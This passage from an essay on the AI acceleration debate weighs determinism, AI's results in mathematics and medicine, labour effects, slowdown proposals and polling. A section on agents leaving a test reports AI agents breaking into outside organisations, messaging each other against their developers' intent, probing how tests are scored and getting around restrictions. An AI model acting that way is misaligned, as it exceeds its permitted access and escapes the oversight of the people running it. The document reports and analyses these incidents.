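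The test is harder to apply to AI. A program that finds flaws in software helps a hospital repair its systems and a thief break into them. The hospital has to repair every flaw, while the thief needs only one, but the hospital can run the program first. Which of them gains more may depend on who gets the program sooner, so looking at the technology alone isn't enough to apply the test. Defensive technologies also tend to be poor business because they protect many people who don't pay for them, as when a school buys equipment to clean its air. Some investors have backed them anyway. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin on its podcast, advertised a programme that gave founders of defensive companies a living stipend in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each.

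Alongside his case for defence, Buterin suggested in January 2025 that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. This makes him an unusual accelerationist, since he wants governments to be able to slow AI development even if they never do so.

In March 2026 Buterin debated Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on the a16z crypto show in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). The programme notes list as topics surveillance, open-source hardware and whether slowing AI is realistic. They reduce the dispute to whether anyone can steer acceleration. If nobody can, d/acc is as unworkable as a pause.

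### Whether the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can steer AI's future very far. Writing for Barnett's company, Mechanize, they compare humanity to a stream that people can dam for a while but that will still reach the valley floor. They base this claim on history and incentives, whereas the founders of e/acc appeal to a will of the universe.

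They begin with simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Civilisations that had never met also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional soldiers.

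The telephone is good evidence that a technology will arrive even if one inventor abstains, but it also suggests that one inventor can't make it arrive much sooner by hurrying. That is a problem for a company that invites engineers to help it accelerate the inevitable. The comparison with Mexico is compatible with very large differences in timing. The Aztecs fought Cortés without iron weapons, more than two thousand years after iron had become common in the Near East.

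Barnett and colleagues anticipate the objection that people have given up some technologies. They reply that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job. They add that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation's restraint is weak evidence. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, they think attempts to prevent it fail, as the American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption did in the 1990s.

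Their best example is nuclear weapons, but the record is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. Most countries that could have built a bomb decided not to, despite the advantage it would have given them. But nobody has managed to abolish the weapons, and nine countries with them are enough to cause a catastrophe. Biological weapons support Mechanize's argument better. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme.

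People seem able to delay a powerful technology and limit its spread, but find it much harder to give it up for good. AI might be easier to control than encryption software, which anyone could copy onto a disk, because training a leading model takes a vast number of chips that only a few factories can make. But a finished model is a file, and once someone publishes it, others can copy it just as easily.

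The theory also risks becoming impossible to refute, because if we decide that a technology lacked an overwhelming advantage only after people have abandoned it, no abandoned technology could count as counterevidence. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the theory leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Drago rejects total determinism in *Technocalvinism* and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

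Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology they can't forgo, and most of their opponents are asking for delay or regulation. Barnett and colleagues therefore still need a reason to want automation sooner, as do the e/acc supporters who call the process unstoppable.

Besides calling automation inevitable, Barnett and his colleagues argue separately that it is desirable because it will bring abundance and cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. Those benefits might well justify hurrying even if automation were easy to prevent.

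*Water Above the Ocean* accepts much of their determinism but draws a gloomier conclusion. If governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness to live well. Workers are more likely to win a guaranteed income or a share in the machines while they can still go on strike, and faster automation gives them less time to do so.

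## What deployed AI has delivered and damaged so far

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. This is one of the boldest predictions about AI's benefits, and Amodei has since become the best-known advocate of slowing AI development. By December 2026, people had used AI enough to start comparing such predictions with results.

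### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks many of these discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He concludes that the main constraint is a shortage of talented researchers, and that AI able to do everything a biologist does could make such discoveries ten times as often. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of Amodei's hopes, including treatments for nearly all inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

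Amodei doesn't think intelligence can remove every obstacle. Cells take days to grow, for example, so he doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year. He is more hopeful about clinical trials, which are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. Trials of a drug that worked very well might take only about a year.

His 5 to 10 years begin only when AI becomes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could happen as early as 2026. A lack of cures today therefore doesn't refute him. But his reasoning suggests that major discoveries in biology should speed up from one a year to something like ten, which could be tested before cures arrive.

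### Proofs that a computer can check

The most dramatic results so far are in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the solution shows the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". In October the company released 722 more manuscripts after giving a model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt.

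On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He worked with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers verified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as experts had already stated it, not an easier claim. Several independent programs then checked the logic, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for the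 result.

The other claims are less secure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof doesn't match the published paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the result is probably right, but the computer checked a different proof from the one in the paper. OpenAI also says its model has proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical basis. The company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Another Navier-Stokes claim followed on 20 November, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team behind it had checked it.

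It is hard to say how much anyone gained by having these proofs now instead of in 2036. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical use, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, though many other results depend on its being true. Mathematicians also want to know why it is true, and they can't learn that from a proof nobody has read. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the rush for solutions could undermine the purpose of mathematics. AI may also help mathematicians understand the proofs. TheZvi's *AI #196* notes that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines.

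These results are good evidence for Amodei's claim that AI can make discoveries that the best human researchers had tried and failed to make. They are weaker evidence for his timetable, because a mathematician can check a proof in a day, while medical research also needs time to grow cells and recruit patients.

### An enzyme, a heart test and a lung drug

Credit for one AI-assisted discovery in biology is already in dispute. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something important. But if the group was a few months from the same conclusion, AI sped up the discovery by only that much.

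Medical AI has some stronger results. In a randomised trial in Taiwan, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, an AI program read heart traces from nearly 16,000 hospital patients and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of the patients whose doctors received alerts had died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients, though the estimate is uncertain and the true benefit could be close to zero. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 per cent more breast cancers and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read.

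Drugs take longer to deliver. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, and in 2025 published a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and regulators normally want a much larger trial before they approve a drug.

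No one appears to have measured an effect of AI yet on the number of drugs that regulators approve or on any country's death rate. An effect on death rates would be hard to detect because deaths vary from year to year. About 3 million Americans die each year, so preventing 1 per cent of those deaths would save 30,000 people, and the difference between a bad flu season and a mild one can be nearly as large.

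An accelerationist can fairly cite the Taiwanese and Swedish trials as evidence that AI has saved lives or probably has. But a program that reads heart traces can't write code or plan an attack, so a government could speed up its use in every hospital while slowing the development of systems like Claude.

### More code, slightly more software

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

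One likely reason is that writing code is only part of the work. If a task takes up a share *f* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that task *k* times as fast, output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

Suppose coding takes 36 per cent of the time on a software project, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, output rises by about 30 per cent. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output would rise by only 56 per cent. Amodei makes the same point about biology when he asks what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. AI could also learn to do the testing, which would raise the limit.

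The gap between coding and releases is a reason to be careful with figures about activity. For example, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, but that figure doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up the company's research.

People's own impressions of how much AI helps them can be wrong too. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved enormously since then. METR later had trouble repeating the experiment because many programmers wouldn't submit tasks they might have to do without AI, which suggests that they, at least, found it useful.

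### Young workers in exposed jobs

Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They didn't find widespread displacement across the economy.

A relative gap of 19 per cent needn't mean that 19 per cent of the jobs disappeared. If employment in the comparison group grew from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed group would have dropped from 100 to about 89, a fall of 11 per cent.

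The main rival explanation is that companies stopped hiring for other reasons. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Companies often do this by not hiring beginners, so young programmers would have suffered even without AI. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared young workers in exposed jobs with others at the same company and still found a gap. They also found that older workers in the same jobs had kept them. These findings count against the idea that the young workers were just at companies that were doing badly, but companies may still have had some other reason to stop hiring junior programmers in particular.

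If AI is the cause, the losses may extend beyond the people who can't find a first job. A company that hires no junior lawyers in 2026 saves money at once, but it will have trouble finding experienced ones in 2036 unless AI can also do their work by then.

### Agents that left the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that wasn't supposed to involve that company. METR found that they were among about 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

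Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is just as badly aligned but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The incidents show that companies can't yet reliably keep their agents inside a test, and that agents sometimes attack targets nobody gave them. They don't prove that a superintelligence would want to kill anyone, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. We also can't tell how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tests went as planned.

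Amodei's forecast also depends on alignment improving more slowly than capability. Alignment might improve just as quickly, and researchers can learn from the incidents. But millions of uneventful conversations with chatbots aren't much reassurance, because a system that can't do great harm will look safe whether or not it would do harm if it could.

### From pausing to pacing

Some people were already asking for a slower pace by the time of the incidents. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, after an agent got around its restrictions again.

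Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Earlier that year he had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which according to Semafor warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. Haggstrom objected to its closing line, "We have no time to lose", and feared that Amodei would press ahead without asking anyone. Eight months later Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

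He still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Studying alignment on the models of that time, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and plan, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to develop AI quickly and pause shortly before the end, and both proposals depend on rivals also pausing.

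*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to accept outside evaluators. Elon Musk agreed in principle, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research itself would slow, though he thought companies could hold back what they had built.

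### Whether AI is already speeding itself up

Amodei's other reason for slowing down is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the process could keep accelerating with no extra researchers or computers. In their basic model, it can if

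*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

- *a* is how much a 1 per cent improvement in AI's algorithms speeds up the search for further improvements, leaving aside help from AI. It can be low, because the easy ideas go first.
- *b* is how much a 1 per cent rise in AI's capabilities speeds up that search.
- *c* is how much a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capabilities.

With invented values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless people add more researchers or computing power. If AI becomes a better researcher and *b* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and progress speeds up by itself.

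Using limited data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point on a common index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The actual figure seems to have been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. AI probably wasn't accelerating by itself when they wrote, but they think the figure has been rising and could pass the threshold soon. They also warn that AI could get much better at improving its own test scores without getting much better at other useful work. In that case, the danger Amodei describes and the cures he promises might not arrive together.

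In November, Amodei proposed a legal limit on the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, one of which would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a powerful new model to build a better one. The proposal would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

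Requiring a wait between AI generations would firmly limit the speed of a runaway process while hardly affecting a slow one. Suppose AI takes three months to build its successor, and each new model works twice as fast as the last. Ten generations would take about six months, with the last few arriving within days of one another. A 14-day wait between generations would stretch this to ten months, and a 60-day wait to two years.

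### The case against slowing down

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed an adjustable cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

People who favour faster AI development were not persuaded. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, also disagreed that the industry should slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*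 (2026) quotes Le Pogam's view, which Andreessen shares, that the rules would let the leading companies shut out everyone else.

Le Pogam is right that regulators can be incompetent or corrupt, but voters and courts can restrain them to some extent, while hardly anyone outside an AI company can restrain its chief executive. Le Pogam's worry about shutting out competitors is harder to assess because Amodei hasn't said how capable a model must be before the rules apply. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who answers such charges by saying that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, while this debate is public.

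Other critics doubt that anything has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company released new models ten days before its shares went on sale in November. OpenAI and Google also released new models that month. Outside evaluators could check the training dates in future, but for now the delay is weak evidence that a company can slow down while its rivals carry on.

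Supporters of a ban think the proposals are much too weak. Congressman Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects even a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up.

Amodei's own forecast gives accelerationists a better argument than any of these replies. If AI will make biology advance ten times as fast, a one- or two-year delay would leave medicine 10 to 20 years of ordinary progress behind where it could have been. Amodei knows what such a delay means for patients, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

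About 62 million people die each year, so even if AI would have prevented every death, a two-year delay would lead to at most 124 million more deaths, or about 1.5 per cent of the people now alive. Someone who counts only the lives of people now alive, and values them equally, should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the extinction risk by more than 1.5 percentage points. Amodei says the extra time could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, but he doesn't give a figure.

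## What each side calls the other, and what surveys show people want

Some critics of Amodei's proposals question his motives instead of his forecasts, and much of the public argument about AI is also about motives. Each side has names for the other, and most of them imply a factual claim about what opponents believe or want. We can check whether that claim is true and whether, if true, it would weaken the opponents' argument.

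### Andreessen's enemies

In a section of his manifesto called "The Enemy", Andreessen claims that a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and life has gone by names such as sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, risk management and existential risk. In the text on the website of his firm, a16z, he says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also thinks his opponents are suffering from a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage.

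Andreessen says many of these ideas derive from communism, but that describes most of the list poorly. The Sustainable Development Goals, for example, are 17 aims that United Nations members adopted in 2015. They include ending preventable deaths of young children, modern energy for everyone, and economic growth of at least 7 per cent a year in the least developed countries. He wants all of those things. Trust and safety teams remove fraud and images of child abuse from websites. They sometimes also remove legitimate opinions, which may be his real complaint, since he lists speech control as an enemy too.

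The description fits degrowth better, because its supporters do want rich countries to produce less and use less energy. But they think people would live better that way, whereas Andreessen says they want "more suffering and death".

Another listed enemy is the "know-it-all credentialed expert", who is unelected and doesn't suffer the consequences of his mistakes. This is true of some experts, but also of some investors. Nobody elected them, and a venture capitalist whose company puts translators out of work keeps his job. Fortune (2023) remarks that the entry should amuse anyone who has watched Silicon Valley over the past couple of decades.

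Gary Marcus complains in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees with him. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has founded AI companies, so he is not against technology.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) responds to the list by citing FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then on trial for fraud. FTX is a good example of why companies need risk management, but it is poor evidence of Andreessen's views, since his firm never invested in it and he doesn't defend fraud. Bankman-Fried was also a major donor to effective altruism, the movement that e/acc mocks, so either side could use him to discredit the other.

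### Doomers, decels and Luddites

A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who puts the chance above 95 per cent, fits the definition, but many people who worry about extinction don't. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, was 5 per cent. Someone can take a 5 per cent risk seriously without believing that AI will probably kill everyone.

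"Decel" is short for "decelerationist." The label fits Amodei if it means someone who wants AI to advance more slowly, but not if it means someone who dislikes progress, since he hopes for a century of progress in biology within ten years.

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Nottinghamshire knitters already worked on machines called stocking frames. They mostly broke frames belonging to employers who cut wages, hired untrained workers or made shoddy stockings, and often left other employers' frames alone. In Yorkshire, the men who finished woollen cloth by hand objected to the machines themselves, which threatened to take their jobs. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

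The Luddites were defending their livelihoods and did not object to science. Both Allen's and Crafts' wage figures suggest that they were right not to expect a quick share of the gains. An accelerationist can reply that if the Luddites had won, cloth would have stayed expensive and everyone's grandchildren would have been poorer. That is a good argument against letting workers veto any machine that threatens their jobs. It has some force against an illustrator who wants to ban AI images, but very little against Yudkowsky, who isn't mainly worried about wages.

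### Thiel on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025 about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition comes to power before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him as saying that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg legionnaires of the Antichrist and said they argue for world government to stop science.

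Thiel's description of these three people is mostly false. Thunberg told the US Congress in 2019 to unite behind the science. Bostrom wants people to build superintelligence eventually, though he has also discussed much stronger global government as a protection against dangerous inventions. Yudkowsky comes closest to the description, since he wants a worldwide treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI. He and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. But in 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology. Gizmodo points out that Thiel used to fund Yudkowsky.

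Thiel's argument about world government doesn't depend on his description of these people.

1. Frightened people will give up a lot of freedom to anyone who promises "peace and safety", a phrase he takes from the Bible.
2. The dangers that frighten them most, such as nuclear war and AI, are global, so they will want a global authority.
3. Nobody could escape a global authority that became a tyranny.
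4. So people who keep warning of catastrophe are helping to create a tyranny, whether they mean to or not.

In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale defends his friend Thiel by arguing that old models can help us think about new problems. Readers can share Thiel's fear of a world state without believing in the Antichrist. Rulers have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept, and inspectors with access to every data centre in the world might abuse it.

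However, a global agreement doesn't have to become a global government. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and they all still govern themselves. A promise of safety also doesn't reliably identify a future tyrant, because honest officials such as fire inspectors promise safety too.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that Thiel has since made the case in print and repeated the lectures in Rome. In Thiel's account, the legionnaires are naive, not wicked. Lichtenberg objects that the label still shuts down debate, because if the people who regulate AI serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss regulation in good faith. This seems right, since anyone who believed that would have little reason to negotiate with regulators over details such as how long a safety test should take.

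### What critics call accelerationists

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them hope that technology will transform human beings or fill space with intelligent life. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build human-level AI grew out of these movements, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics.

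The history is partly right. Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 by trying to hasten superintelligence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, granted $30 million to OpenAI. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", served as president of the British Eugenics Society. But the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. R. A. Fisher was also an enthusiastic eugenicist, but his theorem, which the founders of e/acc rely on, is still correct.

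Torres counts e/acc as another version of the same ideology, which puts accelerationists in one group with the safety advocates they oppose. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the objection that the label combines distinct ideas. Torres could answer that Verdon and Yudkowsky both hope for a great future in space, and disagree mainly about whether building AI soon would get us there or kill us. That is a fair point about intellectual history, but a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know which of them is right about the danger, and the label doesn't separate their positions. It also doesn't fit everyone who fears AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, came to worry about extinction after long careers outside these movements.

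Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar mistake with "cyberlibertarian", a label for people who think that technology brings freedom and that democratic governments get in the way. The label fits Andreessen fairly well, but Belsunces Gonçalves also applies it to longtermists, who give priority to the far future, and many of them have spent years asking governments to regulate AI.

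The journalist Ezra Klein called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism" in a 2023 column. The phrase describes someone who loves new machines but thinks society has grown soft and should recover older virtues. Much in the manifesto fits this description, including its praise of aggression and conquest and its borrowing from Marinetti. The label fits less well if "reactionary" means wanting to restore old hierarchies, since Andreessen says that anyone with a positive attitude and a cheap laptop can contribute, whatever their race or sex. It doesn't fit Crawford, who wants faster progress without the talk of conquest.

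People on each side also call the other a cult. The word suggests that members believe what a leader tells them and can't safely disagree. AI safety has influential figures and its own jargon, and a few small groups around the rationalist movement have deserved the name. But readers of LessWrong, the forum most associated with Yudkowsky, argued at length over Bostrom's case for building superintelligence, and Barnett defended acceleration there. The founders of e/acc talk about the will of the universe, which sounds religious, but anyone can join or leave the movement by changing their Twitter profile.

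### When motives matter

A person's motives matter much more when we have to take their word for something than when we can check it. Andreessen's claim that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create comes from a published paper that anyone can check, so his wealth has no bearing on it. His wealth would matter a great deal if he assured us that a company's unreleased model was safe, because we couldn't check that ourselves.

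Probability theory gives a way to measure how much. When somebody says that a system is safe,

odds that it is safe afterwards = odds before × P(says so | safe) / P(says so | unsafe)

Suppose we think a system is 50 per cent likely to be safe. An independent tester would call it safe 90 per cent of the time if it were safe and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't, so her assurance raises the probability to 90 per cent. An investor would call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 90 per cent of the time if it weren't, so his assurance raises the probability only to about 51 per cent. His interest in the outcome is a reason to ignore his assurance, but it isn't a reason to believe the system is unsafe.

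Investors in AI have a lot to gain from faster development. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. This interest is a reason to give little weight to the firm's unsupported forecasts about safety. Its arguments about how rules burden start-ups are still worth answering, because others can check what the rules cost.

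Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, though he accepts that Thiel may be sincere. The resemblance is a good reason to examine Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute what Thiel says about world government.

AI companies could gain from talking about danger. Bristow and colleagues say such talk makes the companies' products sound powerful, attracts staff and investors, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. It can also lead to rules that small competitors can't afford, which is Andreessen's point about Baptists and bootleggers. So when a company says its own model is too dangerous for its rivals to copy, outsiders should want evidence. But the case for taking the risk of extinction seriously doesn't depend on trusting the companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the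 dangers, and METR, which doesn't sell AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

Critics can also find a selfish motive in whatever a company does. When Amodei supports regulation, they say he wants to exclude competitors, and if he opposed it, they would say he wanted to sell more AI. Because they would accuse him either way, the accusation is weak evidence about which policy is right.

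### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues argue that people hold many different views on AI. They write mainly about the division between researchers who study present harms, such as biased hiring software, and those who study human extinction, but their argument also applies to the dispute over how fast to develop AI. People disagree about how capable AI will soon be, whether companies have too much power, and whether anyone should be able to download a powerful model, among other things. A person's answer to one question often doesn't predict their answer to another.

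| | Does AI pose a serious extinction risk? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | No | Faster AI with few rules |
| Gebru | No | Systems for specific tasks, and companies that answer for present harms |
| Buterin | Yes | Faster defensive technology, with an emergency brake on AI |
| Amodei | Yes | A slower pace, but no ban |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | A worldwide ban |

Gebru and Andreessen agree about the risk of human extinction from AI, but they agree about almost nothing else. Bostrom doesn't fit neatly into either camp because he advises hurrying and then pausing.

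Optimism about AI can go together with support for regulation. A 2025 Pew Research Center report compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, all surveyed in 2024. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with only 17 per cent of the public. But 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

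### What the polls asked

Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll that CBS News and YouGov held the week before. Two polls from 2025 used other questions about pace. Gallup ran one with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which studies technological competition between countries, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, ran the other.

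| Poll | American adults | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development | Most want it slower, very few want it stopped |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Whether to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% keep the rules, 9% as fast as possible |
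| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never; 5% for fast, unregulated development |

All four polls found very little support for going faster, but they don't all measure the same thing. AP-NORC's question mentions neither the benefits of speed nor its dangers. Gallup's question mentions a downside of going fast, which is weaker rules on safety and data security. Its only alternative to keeping the rules is developing AI as quickly as possible. That probably helps explain why Gallup found more support for the slower option. A question about whether to slow AI down even if cancer treatments arrived five years later would remind people of a downside of going slow, and would probably get a different answer.

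The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI, so its result doesn't show how people feel about a program that reads breast scans. The 64 per cent also includes both people who want proof of safety first and people who never want such AI. Amodei could belong to the first group but not the second.

Answers about China also depend on how the question is worded. In the CBS poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half said that competing with China should be a highly important priority for the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People can think that America must stay ahead without ranking competition among the government's main priorities. They can also consistently want AI to slow down and America to stay ahead, as long as China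 slows down too.

AP-NORC's results are more evidence that the public is not split into two camps. About 80 per cent of adults said that keeping AI under human control was highly important, and about 50 per cent said the same of promoting innovation. These add up to 130 per cent, so at least 30 per cent must have said both. Majorities of both parties said that AI was developing too fast, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

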